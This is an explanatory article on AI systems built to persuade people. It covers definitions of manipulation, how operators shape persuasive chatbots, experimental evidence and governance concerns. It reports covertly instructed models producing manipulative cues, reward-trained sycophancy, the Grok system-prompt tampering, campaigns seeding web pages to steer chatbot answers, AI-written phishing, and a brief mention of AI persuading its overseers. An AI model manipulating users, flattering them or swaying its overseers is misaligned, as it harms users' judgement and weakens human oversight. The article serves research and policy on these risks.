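# AI systems designed to influence beliefs and behaviour: the governance concerns and the scattered evidence on their effects

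## What is an AI system designed to influence people?

A generative AI system is a product built on a model that produces text, speech or images, together with its instructions, tools and interface. Some of these products are designed to change what people think or do. A political campaign runs a chatbot to win votes, a shop runs a sales agent, a health service runs a coach that gets people walking, and researchers build tools that talk believers out of conspiracy theories. Other products influence their users without that being their stated purpose. Much of the influence is welcome. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, written largely at Google DeepMind, point out that customers of weight-management and coaching services sign up because they want someone to push them.

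### Persuasion, manipulation, deception, nudging

Suppose a dental clinic wants a patient, Tom, to book an overdue check-up, and a chat assistant handles the clinic's messages.

Persuasion means changing someone's beliefs, attitudes or actions through communication, typically by giving reasons the person can inspect and reject. For example, the assistant might explain in its message to Tom that early gum disease seldom hurts and that a check-up costs less than a filling. Tom can look up both claims and still decline the check-up.

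Manipulation works by deceiving people, exploiting their weaknesses or bypassing their judgement. For example, if a user once said in a chat that he hates his smile, a message could exploit that insecurity by mentioning the photographs at his sister's wedding.

Deception creates a false belief, as when a message says only one slot is left this month but the calendar is half empty. Researchers mostly treat deception as one kind of manipulation, but manipulation doesn't require falsehood. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a person who tries to keep someone off a plane just by talking about real recent crashes.

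Nudging changes the setting of a choice but leaves every option open. The link in Tom's message opens on an appointment for Tuesday at nine, already filled in, which he has to cancel if he doesn't want it. People have long disagreed about whether nudges manipulate. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) argues that it depends on whether the nudge is hidden and whether it exploits a weakness or corrects one. By this test, nutrition labels don't manipulate, while putting the salad at eye level in a cafeteria plausibly does, though it may still be justified. Defenders of nudging reply that something has to go at eye level. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026) counters that passengers in a packed subway car can't help bumping into each other, but that doesn't make it acceptable to bump a rival for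 a job out of the door just as it closes.

Researchers also define "persuasion" differently. El-Sayed and colleagues use it for both reasoned argument and manipulation, whereas Susser and colleagues reserve it for influence through reasons. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, a review of the research on language models, also use the broader definition, because a person or machine instructed to change a stranger's mind is likely to mix the two. So when an experiment finds a model "persuasive", that usually means people's answers changed, by whatever means.

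### Why the borders stay disputed

The definitions classify Tom's wedding message differently. Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence, which affects people in ways they aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. On this account, if Tom sees at once what the clinic is doing and books anyway, the clinic tried to manipulate him and failed.

Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, finds it too narrow to define manipulation as hidden influence. Buyers may know why a house viewing smells of fresh cookies, and the smell can still influence them. A subscriber who gives up halfway through a deliberately exhausting cancellation process usually knows what is happening, too. Other definitions also have problems. If manipulation is whatever bypasses conscious reasoning, then taking a credible witness's word counts as manipulation, while charm and peer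 pressure may not. If manipulation is trickery, someone has to intend the trick, which makes the definition hard to apply to software.

Klenk proposes that manipulation is a form of indifference. Influence is manipulative when it aims to work and its method was not chosen in order to show the other person reasons. By this definition, the wedding message is manipulative whether or not Tom sees through it. An automated system can also be manipulative, because one can ask what function a method serves without asking about anyone's state of mind. The definition may be too broad. Klenk concedes that generative AI might count as manipulative by its nature, in which case the word would not help distinguish good products from bad ones. Some philosophers have stopped looking for a definition. Shlomo Cohen, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out at length, treats manipulation as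 a cluster of features that cases share to a greater or lesser degree.

This matters outside philosophy because, as Klenk argues, how researchers define manipulation affects which cases they notice and which they miss. An engineer who equates manipulation with hidden influence will add a disclosure label, check that users notice it, and consider the job done. But the label does nothing about cases like Klenk's example of a health assistant whose output openly shames a user over a meal they have just ordered.

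El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish harms by where they come from, which doesn't require settling all this. Outcome harm comes from what the person ends up believing or doing. Process harm comes from the way the influence worked, when it exploited biases or misrepresented facts and so damaged the person's ability to decide. If an app uses sound evidence to persuade someone to eat a healthier diet, and the diet turns into an eating disorder, that is an outcome harm with no process harm. Tom's wedding message is a process harm with a good outcome, since his teeth get checked.

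They want developers to focus on the process of influence rather than its outcomes, partly because outcomes depend so heavily on the person. Advice to count calories can help one user and endanger another who is already underweight. They acknowledge that this approach is weaker when a conversation mixes good and bad means of influence, as real ones do. A fitness coach can cite solid studies and shame a client's body in the same session. Someone then has to decide which sentences are acceptable, and Klenk doubts that the words alone are enough to judge by, since "you promised" can be a guilt trip or a fair reminder.

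### Built to persuade, steered in secret, or trained to please

Some products are openly designed to influence people. El-Sayed and colleagues mention a writing assistant with a "persuasive tone" setting and a company that sells persuasive content generation. A campaign chatbot or a stop-smoking coach also fits this description if its users know what it is for.

A general assistant can also serve an operator's purpose without the user knowing. The simplest tool is the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives a model and users normally do not see. An operator could use it to make a travel assistant favour one airline while still appearing neutral. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) bases its definition of AI manipulation on objectives hidden from the user, and cites experiments by Shen and colleagues in which agents with hidden incentives shifted users' beliefs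 during everyday advice conversations.

An operator who gives an AI system a hidden goal may get some manipulation without asking for it. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro with a covert goal under two sets of instructions. The first told the model to use specific manipulative tactics. The second gave only the goal and told the model not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone. In conversations about public policy, 30.3% of the model's responses contained at least one manipulative cue, such as an appeal to fear or guilt, under the first set of instructions, compared with 8.8% under the second. Another language model counted the cues, so the exact figures may be somewhat off.

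Other systems influence people as a by-product of pleasing or engaging them. After a first, general stage of training, companies put a model through post-training, which shapes how it behaves in conversation. Often, people rate the model's answers and training rewards whatever they rate highly. Carroll and colleagues explain that raters approve of what seems good to them. If a confident tone wins approval for a wrong answer, training strengthens the tone. The same process can increase sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. Rewarding clicks or viewing time creates similar incentives, even if nobody at the company wanted the result.

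The line between design and side effect is not always clear. Klenk describes website owners who let software test variants of a page and automatically adopt the version that sells best. That page may contain a trick that no one thought of. The owner never intended the trick, but did choose sales as the measure and didn't look at the winning page. A company that trains its chatbot for longer sessions is in much the same position. If its staff have seen what the training produces and released the product anyway, it is hard to call the result a side effect.

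Researchers have no agreed way to find out what a model itself intended. Common definitions of lying require a speaker with beliefs and intentions, and Jones and Bergen report that researchers disagree on whether language models have either. Carroll and colleagues try a less demanding notion, on which a system has intent if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. A formal version tests whether the system had alternatives, and whether its action was at least as good as any of them, judged by its own goals and its own model of the world. A language model's goals and model of the world are implicit, so researchers can't observe them directly. But if a definition of manipulation leaves out intent, a single random misstep during training would count as manipulation.

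Jones and Bergen suggest looking for causes instead. A model's text may be persuasive because its training data contained persuasive language, because training rewarded persuasion, or because an instruction called for it. Looking at causes also helps to distinguish strategic falsehoods from random errors. A system's falsehoods are strategic if it produces true answers by default and false ones only when a reward or an instruction favours them. To assign responsibility, *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) proposes imputing intention from the designers, the product's purpose, the user, or, as with negligence, the foreseeable effect. The exchange still feels the same to Tom. Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, stresses that people experience a chatbot's output as if someone had meant it, even when they know better.

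### How an operator makes a system persuasive

The dental clinic most likely rents a model from a large company and adapts it. The clinic can't script the replies, because the model generates them by probability. But builders can shape the information the system bases its replies on, including information about its own role, the user and the situation, according to *Understanding Persuasive Interactions between Generative Social Agents and Humans* (Vonschallen, Schmiedel and Eyssel, 2026).

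The system prompt comes first because it takes minutes to write. It assigns a role (a friendly receptionist), a goal (getting overdue patients to book) and perhaps some tactics and limits. One sentence forbidding false urgency may keep the system from offering Tom the "last free slot" when others are open.

Post-training changes the model itself and costs more. The clinic's supplier could train the model further on transcripts of chats that ended in a booking. Or it could use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many replies and training strengthens those that earn a reward, in this case for a booking. Jones and Bergen note that this might discover methods of persuasion that no human had thought of, much as the same technique has produced Go programs that play better than their makers. Feedback is also easy to collect, since it can come from clicks, expressions of agreement,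 or the judgments of another model standing in for human readers.

The assistant can also use personal data, some of it already in the clinic's records and the rest collected by asking the user. El-Sayed and colleagues see little wrong with personalisation as such, since reminding someone with a history of burnout why rest matters is just good argument. The danger is that the same data make manipulation more precise, for instance by showing which users are anxious enough to be swayed by fear. Experiments have produced conflicting results on how much tailoring adds to persuasion.

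The operator also chooses the sources. Many systems fetch documents and compose their answers from them, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. If the clinic's library holds a dozen leaflets on gum disease and nothing on how often low-risk adults need a check-up, Tom can get a lopsided picture even if every sentence he reads is true. Jones and Bergen give the selective use of facts as their example of a case with no clear line between rational persuasion and manipulation.

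The last part of such a system is its interface. A human name, a warm voice and the word "I" all make a program seem more like a person. Defaults and the order of options nudge users toward particular choices. In 2019, Susser and colleagues were already describing digital platforms as choice environments that adjust in real time to the data they record about each user. In a conversation, the system can also time its arguments, holding one back until the user has revealed enough to make it persuasive.

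### How researchers measure influence

Much of the evidence comes from survey experiments. Researchers recruit participants, randomly assign each one to a message or a conversation, and question them afterwards. People who choose to chat with a campaign's bot differ from people who don't, so simply comparing the two groups wouldn't isolate the bot's effect. Large groups assigned at random start out much alike in age, politics and openness to persuasion, so a clear difference between them afterwards suggests that the message or conversation caused it.

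Akbulut and colleagues ran nine such studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants first rated their view of, say, a policy on a scale from 0 to 100. About two thirds then discussed it with the model for at least five exchanges, while the rest flipped through information cards. Everyone rated the policy again. The researchers then gave them a chance to sign a petition or donate part of their bonus to a non-profit, which participants later learned was invented.

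The choice of control group affects how persuasive a chatbot looks. Those cards were one-sided, like the model, so the comparison measures what a conversation adds to one-sided reading. In another common design, the control group talks to the same model about something unrelated. That design compares persuasion with no persuasion at all, so the same chatbot will tend to look more persuasive.

Ratings and petitions measure efficacy, or how well a system influences people, but they do not distinguish good arguments from bad tactics. Akbulut and colleagues therefore also measured propensity, or how often the model attempts manipulative tactics, and found that it did not consistently predict efficacy.

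Invented numbers show how the results work. Say 1,000 patients rate how worthwhile yearly check-ups are, and the average is 50 out of 100. Half of them talk with the clinic's assistant about check-ups and finish at 58. The other half talk with it about holidays and finish at 52. Answers drift a little when people face the same question twice, so the control group's two points come off:

(58 − 50) − (52 − 50) = 6 percentage points.

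The effect in standard deviations is its size in points divided by the standard deviation of the ratings, which measures how much people's answers vary. If the standard deviation is 24 points, a six-point effect is 6 ÷ 24 = 0.25. On a question where people mostly agree, with a standard deviation of 12, the same six points would be 0.5.

Effects on actions are measured by comparing the share of people in each group who act. If 30% of the first group then book a check-up and 24% of the second group do, the effect is six percentage points. Akbulut and colleagues report odds ratios, which here would be (30 ÷ 70) ÷ (24 ÷ 76), or about 1.36. That figure looks more impressive but describes the same bookings. An average also doesn't show how the change is spread across people. An average change of six points on the rating scale could mean that every patient moved slightly, or that one in ten moved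 by sixty points and the rest didn't move.

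## Why does this influence worry researchers and governments?

Researchers and governments worry about AI systems that hold millions of conversations at once, about votes, savings or medicine, for operators whose interests may differ from their users'. Similar software that shifts a dental clinic's patients' view of check-ups by six points gives a government no reason to worry. Researchers and officials make several separate arguments for concern, some much better supported than others.

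### Cheap conversation in any quantity

The argument from scale is that a chatbot can respond to people's objections, costs its operator almost nothing for each extra conversation, and is about as persuasive as an ordinary person. Leaflets are also cheap but can't answer questions, while a canvasser who can answer them needs training and visits perhaps a few dozen homes in an evening. If all three claims about chatbots are true, a small group with a modest budget can do what used to take a large organisation.

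*Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) raised the further possibility that humanlike systems would form lasting relationships with their users and become more persuasive as a result. El-Sayed and colleagues also attribute the new risk to the back-and-forth of a conversation and how long it can go on. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concludes that AI systems in experiments are often at least as good as non-expert humans at changing people's views.

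What the argument leaves out is exposure, meaning whether, and how often, a person actually receives the persuasive content. Bengio and colleagues point out that getting content in front of people often costs more than producing it. Take an invented state with 4 million voters, where a campaign gets 2% of them to chat with its bot and one in a hundred of those changes their vote:

4,000,000 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 800 votes.

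Winning 800 votes could decide a very close race. But the campaign would first have to find 80,000 people willing to talk to its software, which is the hard part, and a more capable model doesn't help with that. Many of the people who agree to talk will already support the candidate. An opponent with its own bot would also win back some of the 800 votes.

People have overestimated the influence of new media before. In 1938 American newspapers reported that Orson Welles's radio play *The War of the Worlds* had caused a mass panic, but media historians later found little sign of one. In *Sophistry on steroids* (2025), the philosopher McKenna points out that marketing and propaganda typically have small effects on attitudes, if any. Following the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, McKenna attributes this to people watching for signs that a speaker is untrustworthy or doesn't have their interests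 at heart. This vigilance may limit how far any technology can move them. But most of the evidence comes from posters, broadcasts and adverts, which couldn't respond to their audience, so it is a weaker guide to the effects of conversation.

### A few companies, and the Grok episode

Another concern is that a company can change how its chatbot answers every user at once, and it doesn't have to tell anyone. This matters even if chatbots are not unusually persuasive, because ChatGPT alone had 700 million weekly users by late 2025. Whoever controls a chatbot's instructions therefore has a kind of influence that no newspaper owner had, since a newspaper's critics can buy a copy and read it.

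An episode in May 2025 showed how easily someone can change what a chatbot says about politics. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, answers questions publicly on the social network X. On 14 May it started bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to people who had asked about baseball or a streaming service. xAI said the next day that someone had changed Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions it follows, without authorisation. The change told Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. xAI didn't name the person, but promised to publish Grok's system prompts, tighten its review of changes and monitor the bot around the clock.

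Nobody showed that the replies persuaded anyone, and they may well have had the opposite effect. The episode does show that one person with access could change what a widely used chatbot told everybody. Users noticed quickly because the replies were absurd and public. If the edit had affected only answers to questions about South Africa, in private chats, it might have lasted much longer.

Competition is usually cited as the safeguard against slanted chatbot answers, and it is a reasonable one as long as the chatbots are independent of each other, since users can leave a company caught slanting its answers. In the weeks before the American midterm elections of 2026, the chatbots were sometimes not independent, because several cited the same website. *How an obscure website became a force in America's election information machine* (Duncan and Schaul, 2026) describes this site, the Ballot Brief,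 which one man, Ben Torres Ezrick, built by sending AI agents across the web to compile profiles of candidates. In the Washington Post's tests, ChatGPT cited it in 22% of its answers about the election and Microsoft's Copilot in 75%. Anthropic's Claude relied on established voter guides at first, then started linking to the site as well.

Among other mistakes, the Ballot Brief credited Senator Jon Husted with supporting a bill that had passed before he took office, and Copilot repeated that error. A voter who checked one chatbot's answer against another's might not have caught it, because both answers could have come from Ezrick's website.

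### Conversations that outsiders can't see

A false or manipulative claim made in a chat with an AI system can go unanswered because nobody able to answer it knows about it. When a campaign runs a television advert, its opponents, journalists and regulators see it too, and they can object if it is misleading. A chat reaches one person, and the next person may get different arguments.

A person's relationship with an AI system may also last a long time. Klenk describes a woman in a café confiding in an old friend, a chatbot that reassured her when she lost her job. For a while the chatbot became oddly forgetful and shallow, until someone fixed it. People at the next table could not have told that it had changed, or why.

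Canvassers and door-to-door salesmen have always persuaded people in private, out of their rivals' hearing, and they leave no transcript. A chatbot company usually has transcripts, which its staff can search and a court or regulator could demand. Outsiders can also question the chatbots themselves, as The Washington Post did when it asked six of them for a voter guide for an address in every American county. But testers can't reproduce the answer the same system would give to someone it has been talking to for a year.

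### Selling inside the conversation

The commercial worry is a conflict of interest. People use an assistant as an adviser and tell it things they wouldn't tell a shop. If the company behind the assistant earns money when they buy something or keep chatting, it has a reason to bias the advice. According to Bengio and colleagues, many companies are beginning to place sponsored content in AI conversations or put AI sales agents on their websites.

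A chatbot's recommendation can itself be an advert, whereas a search engine can show adverts in a box beside its results. In January 2026, OpenAI announced a test of adverts in ChatGPT and promised to label them, keep them separate from the answers and not let them influence those answers. That would solve much of the problem if the company keeps its promises, but users have no easy way to check whether adverts are influencing the answers.

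Defenders of using AI to sell things can fairly call it ordinary commerce. Shop assistants have long worked on commission, and advertising pays for services that many users couldn't otherwise afford. Customers can use AI too, and Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that complaints written with it were 9 percentage points more likely to win compensation than those people wrote themselves. This defence is strongest when buyers can judge what they are buying, which is easier with headphones than with a pension, where bad advice may go unnoticed for thirty years.

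### Fraud and covert political campaigns

Doubts about AI's power to persuade people en masse are least reassuring when it comes to fraud, because a scheme may be profitable even if only one recipient in ten thousand pays. AI also makes it cheap to write each recipient a different message. Bengio and colleagues reproduce a test email that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote from an AI-compiled profile of its target. The email compliments the target on a recent paper about phishing and invites them to click through to a research project. They also cite a study in which people mistook cloned voices for the real speaker 80% of the time.

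It is harder to say how much fraud AI has added. Bengio and colleagues find no comprehensive and reliable statistics on the harm from fake content, partly because victims are embarrassed and institutions keep quiet. The cases show that criminals use these tools, but not how many of the victims would have escaped a scam that didn't use AI.

The fear about political interference was that governments and extremists would flood social media with convincing fakes. They have tried, but AI companies that investigated influence operations using their models found little evidence that people had shared the material widely, and only about 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media is classified as AI-generated. These findings cover public posts, so they provide little evidence about operations that target the sources chatbots use for their answers.

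### Candidates who court the chatbots

Chatbots now search the web as they answer, so a person who changes web pages can change the answers. Many legitimate politicians are already trying to influence those pages.

The New York Times' *US politicians are trying to change what chatbots say about them* (2026) describes Dustin Lloyd, a candidate in a Democratic primary for Missouri's state legislature. When asked whom to support, a chatbot recommended his opponent, Tanya Lakins, citing her focus on small businesses. Lloyd also focused on small businesses, but his website hardly showed it. He got a report from CampSight, a tool from the progressive group Run for Something, and published a question-and-answer page about himself. The chatbot then recommended him.

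Caucus AI, a company that tracks what chatbots tell voters about candidates, found that new text on Wikipedia took about 12 minutes to reach a chatbot's answer. It also found that three chatbots repeated the slogan of Mary Peltola, a Senate candidate in Alaska, "Fish. Family. Freedom." The company couldn't explain why that slogan appeared in their answers.

Consultants offer more ambitious plans. The Jerusalem Post's *US political candidates tailor messages for AI models used by voters* (2026), a Reuters story, describes a pitch by the Texas firm Visigent to Mike Minogue, a Republican running for governor of Massachusetts. The firm proposed hundreds of policy pages written for chatbots to pick up and paid placements on websites the models already cite. It would then monitor the chatbots' answers and keep changing the content until those answers reflected Minogue's platform. The campaign didn't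 respond to Reuters, and nothing in the story shows that it accepted the proposal.

The people involved disagree about how well this works. Jordan Haines, chief technology officer of Run for Something, which built CampSight, told Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) that candidates have "an immense amount of control". Beth Simone Noveck, who studies democracy and AI at Northeastern University, told The New York Times that the process is really difficult to control because the models change so unpredictably. Lloyd's case doesn't settle the disagreement, because chatbots can answer the same question differently on different days. It also concerns only one chatbot's recommendation and provides no evidence about votes.

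The potential audience is large. Schaul and Duncan (2026), in *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, report a survey in which two in five Americans said they had used AI to look up election information. The head of the organisation behind that survey told Reuters that about a quarter of eligible voters had asked a chatbot about a candidate when deciding how to vote.

Lloyd's page is hard to object to, because he published facts about himself under his own name, and a voter who asked about him got a fuller answer. Chatbots also make many errors that such pages could correct. Before Scotland's parliamentary election in May 2026, the think tank Demos found that more than a third of AI answers to questions about the vote were inaccurate, and some chatbots had invented candidates or scandals. Visigent's paid placements are easier to object to, because a voter would see the chatbot's recommendation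 but not that a campaign had paid for the material behind it. This is hidden influence by Susser and colleagues' definition, even if the material is accurate.

A foreign government could use the same methods. Dewey Square Group, a public-affairs firm, found that far-right sites and sites with very low factual integrity had made themselves easier for AI tools to read than centre-left or highly factual ones. Sometimes the reason was mundane, as with Ballotpedia, a long-established election reference site whose faulty security settings had been blocking ChatGPT.

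### Users who are easier to sway

Most people may ignore a chatbot's suggestion, while someone who is lonely, grieving or delusional may act on it. A chatbot can find out during a conversation which kind of person it is talking to. According to Stuff's *Is your AI chatbot manipulating you* (2026), vendors suggest that their products can read a user's emotional state from text, voice or facial expression and adjust the persuasive strategy to match. These claims show what vendors think their customers want, though they don't prove that the feature works.

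The counterargument is that this responsiveness also helps people, often the same people it harms. Klenk lists support when human help is unavailable as one of the technology's benefits. In one experiment, short conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, and the effect was still present two months later. A rule that stopped chatbots from responding to a user's fears would also prevent these benefits. This is a good argument against banning emotional responsiveness, but it does not excuse companies for ignoring the minority of users who are harmed, some of them after months of using a companion product.

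### How confident is the International AI Safety Report?

The report by Bengio and colleagues gives governments a common reference on these issues but makes no policy recommendations. More than 100 experts contributed to it, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. It is the successor to a report that world leaders commissioned at the Bletchley Park summit in 2023.

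The report gives no probabilities for its conclusions on influence and manipulation, but its wording indicates how certain they are. It treats as established that talking to an AI system can measurably change people's beliefs in laboratory conditions. It describes real-world evidence as limited, and manipulative use as documented but not yet widespread. It makes few firm predictions about the future. Risks could rise sharply as companies train on user feedback and people come to depend on the systems, or they could level off because persuasion is difficult outside the laboratory, where people suffer the consequences of acting on false beliefs and usually hear from more than one side.

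When the first edition appeared in January 2025, researchers worried mostly about misleading content broadcast on a large scale. They now pay more attention to flattery and emotional exploitation. Bengio and colleagues also note that an AI system might use persuasion on the people who oversee it, which is a reason to have safeguards that no single person can lift.

The International AI Safety Report 2026 describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments, in which a rule made too early may be useless or harmful, but waiting for proof may leave people unprotected. Manipulation is especially hard to address because, according to the report, measures against it would probably also restrict useful products in education, emotional support and commerce. The report's evidence ends in December 2025, before the midterm campaigns began rewriting their websites for chatbots.

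### Hypersuasion, or sophistry on steroids

Philosophers disagree about whether this is a new kind of influence. Floridi (2024), in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, thinks it is and calls it "hypersuasion", a pervasive ability to shape people's capacity for free and independent decisions by subtly guiding their thoughts, emotions and actions in directions algorithms have set in advance. Personalisation and predictive power make this possible, and it extends from the next film someone watches to their choice of school, job or party.

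*The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) warns that nudging by AI systems risks "a kind of soft totalitarianism". A society learns partly because many people try different things and correct their own mistakes. If one system steers them all towards the same option because it seems sensible, fewer people will discover if it is wrong.

McKenna considers Floridi's position alarmist, since studies mostly find AI about as persuasive as people, and people aren't very persuasive. This objection only partly applies, because many of Floridi's examples involve recommender systems, which select what people see, whereas McKenna's evidence comes from messages and debates intended to change minds. We can't tell from a small effect in a debate how much a decade of selected news influences people. But Floridi offers no measurements of hypersuasion.

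McKenna then asks whether persuasive AI threatens rationality even when it gives honest arguments for conclusions its operators believe. Suppose a user who favours taxing the rich more heavily reads a chatbot's good arguments against it, thinks them over and becomes less sure. A rational person responds to new evidence in this way. The user may have to trust figures they cannot check, but human sources also lie and make mistakes. The chatbot would be a worse source than a well-informed friend but a better one than an ill-informed friend.

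This moves a little fast. A convincing argument is usually some evidence for its conclusion, because it is easier to argue well for what is true. How much evidence it provides depends on a ratio:

P(convincing argument | claim is true) ÷ P(convincing argument | claim is false).

If a system can argue equally well for either side on request, a listener who can't check the premises learns almost nothing from finding its argument convincing, because it would be about as convincing if the claim were false. The same is true of a good barrister, which is why courts hear arguments from both sides.

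McKenna has a similar worry. Chatbots resemble the popular image of the Sophists, the paid teachers of rhetoric in ancient Greece, because they will argue for whatever the customer wants. People can't think of every argument themselves, so they depend on what McKenna calls a "marketplace of arguments", supplied by friends, newspapers, universities and think tanks. This marketplace works tolerably well if the arguments on offer roughly represent the good ones that exist. AI makes arguments almost free to produce, but only a handful of companies can afford to build the leading models. Those companies could therefore decide which arguments people mostly encounter, even with the best intentions.

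Building a leading model is very expensive, but using one isn't. Through the Ballot Brief, Ezrick supplied much of the material for two of the world's biggest chatbots almost alone. Yet after the Washington Post showed OpenAI its results, the site's share of ChatGPT's answers fell from 22% to 4%. So although anyone can supply arguments to chatbots, a few companies decide which ones appear in the answers.

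People who agree on rules for acceptable persuasion may still disagree about how to apply them. McKenna imagines health officials using chatbots to promote a new vaccine that has passed every regulatory test and needs very high uptake. A rule that permits AI persuasion for true conclusions would allow the campaign, but parents who distrust the vaccine would say the rule forbids it. They would probably come to distrust the chatbots too.

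## How far can a conversation with an AI change someone's views?

In experiments, a single conversation with a chatbot has moved people's answers by about 2 to 17 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The size of the change depends a lot on the subject. On political questions, most of the change fades within months.

In newer tests of typed conversation, AI was clearly better at changing minds than people, including professional persuaders. McKenna's earlier view that AI is only about as persuasive as people was a fair reading of the experiments available at the time.

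### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Psychologists long suspected that facts couldn't shift conspiracy beliefs, because people hold them to meet a need, such as feeling in control. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) tested the simpler explanation that nobody had offered believers good enough facts. Someone convinced that the 2020 American election was stolen often knows more about it than the friend who tries to argue, and a general debunking article won't address the specific evidence the believer has in mind.

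Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. GPT-4 Turbo used this description to try to talk them out of the theory in three rounds of conversation, which took about eight minutes. A control group talked with the model about something unrelated. Belief fell 16.8 points more in the treated group than in the control group in one experiment, and 12.3 points more in another. In the experiment with the larger effect, 27% of treated participants ended up below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group. The researchers asked these participants about their belief again after 10 days and two months, and found no significant change since the conversation.

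The figures above come from the original paper, which later needed correcting. In June 2026 the journal Science published Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, which explained that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. Costello, Pennycook and Rand's corrected dataset, released that September, covers 2,044 believers instead of 2,190. It still shows belief falling by about 20% of its starting level, and the effect is still present two months later. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students have reproduced the results in two experiments of their own.

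*Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (2025) tested whether people changed their minds because they thought a computer must be objective. It presented the same model to some of its 955 participants as an AI and to others as a human expert. The label made no significant difference, so it was probably the arguments themselves that persuaded people. The same kind of conversation can also do harm. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) instructed models to argue for a conspiracy theory, and belief in it rose substantially.

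### Voters in three countries

Elections are a harder test, because voters have already heard many of the arguments and have often taken a side. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) report experiments they ran around the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. They randomly assigned each participant to a chatbot that argued for one of the two main candidates. About 2,300 Americans, 1,500 Canadians and 2,100 Poles took part.

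In the American experiment, the chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale after about six minutes. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, put this at roughly four times the average effect of political adverts tested in 2016 and 2020. David Rand, who worked on both this study and the conspiracy trial, told Scientific American that it was "not a huge effect" but substantially bigger than one would expect from adverts. The effects in Canada and Poland were larger, plausibly because few Americans were still making up their minds about Donald Trump in 2024.

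Lin and colleagues also asked people how they would vote if the election were held that day. The share choosing Harris was 3.1 percentage points higher among people who had talked to a pro-Harris chatbot than among those who had talked to a pro-Trump one. This gap combines the effects of two chatbots arguing for opposing candidates. Among people who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot, her share rose 2.1 points from their earlier answers, which is closer to what a campaign could expect if its opponent had no chatbot. The gaps between the opposing groups were 8 to 10 points in Canada and 6 to 9 points in Poland.

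The American chatbots also made a candidate's existing supporters a little more likely to say they would vote. The difference was 4 to 5 points among supporters who had not been certain to vote, and less than one point among those who had. All these results are stated intentions, and the researchers added the analysis of vote choice afterwards. Nature Asia (2025) also cautions that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, while a voter chatting with an assistant at home might not know this.

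### AI against debaters and canvassers

An effect of a few points is hard to judge without knowing how far a person could have shifted someone's views in the same conversation. The earlier studies that found AI and humans about equally persuasive often used online workers with little training and little reason to try. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, recruited much stronger human persuaders. Their four experiments involved 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

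In the three experiments on political attitudes, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals. Software then connected them to either an AI model or a human persuader. They typed back and forth for a median of 14 minutes, then rated the proposal again. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a person or a machine. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about a neutral topic. The persuading models, which included versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini, had instructions to supply plenty of information. This tactic had worked best in an earlier study of nearly 77,000 people, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025).

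| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect compared with the control group (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Laypeople selected by tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The selected laypeople were the best of 1,154 people who had competed over three weeks to change strangers' minds. All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the ten proposals they expected to argue best, and the researchers paid them for about eight hours of preparation. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. Each of the three groups competed for a top prize of £1,000. The selected laypeople and the debaters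 also earned a bonus for each conversation, which rose with their performance relative to the AI.

A group average could hide a few unusually persuasive people, so Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a separate effect for each persuader in the first two experiments. The highest of the 318 estimates was 9.9 points, below the AI's average of 13.9. Each estimate rests on few conversations, and the statistical model pulls it towards the group's average to allow for luck. Without that adjustment, three persuaders appeared to beat the AI, but chance alone would produce about 16 such results.

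The AI also won over more opponents. Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

### Coaching the debaters and slowing down the AI

Chess players improved by studying programs that could beat them, and persuaders might improve the same way. Forty-three of the debaters came back for two four-hour coaching sessions. They could practise against the AI, read its instructions, and see how much each of their past conversations had changed the other person's views. They could also look up what the AI would have written in their place at any point in an old transcript.

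The coaching changed how they argued. Their messages grew by 19%, and they made 54% more factual claims per conversation. But their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, which could easily be chance. The AI's lead over them was 4.1 points, compared with 6.0 before the coaching. (The earlier lead is 4.6 in the table because that analysis pools the AI's results across experiments.)
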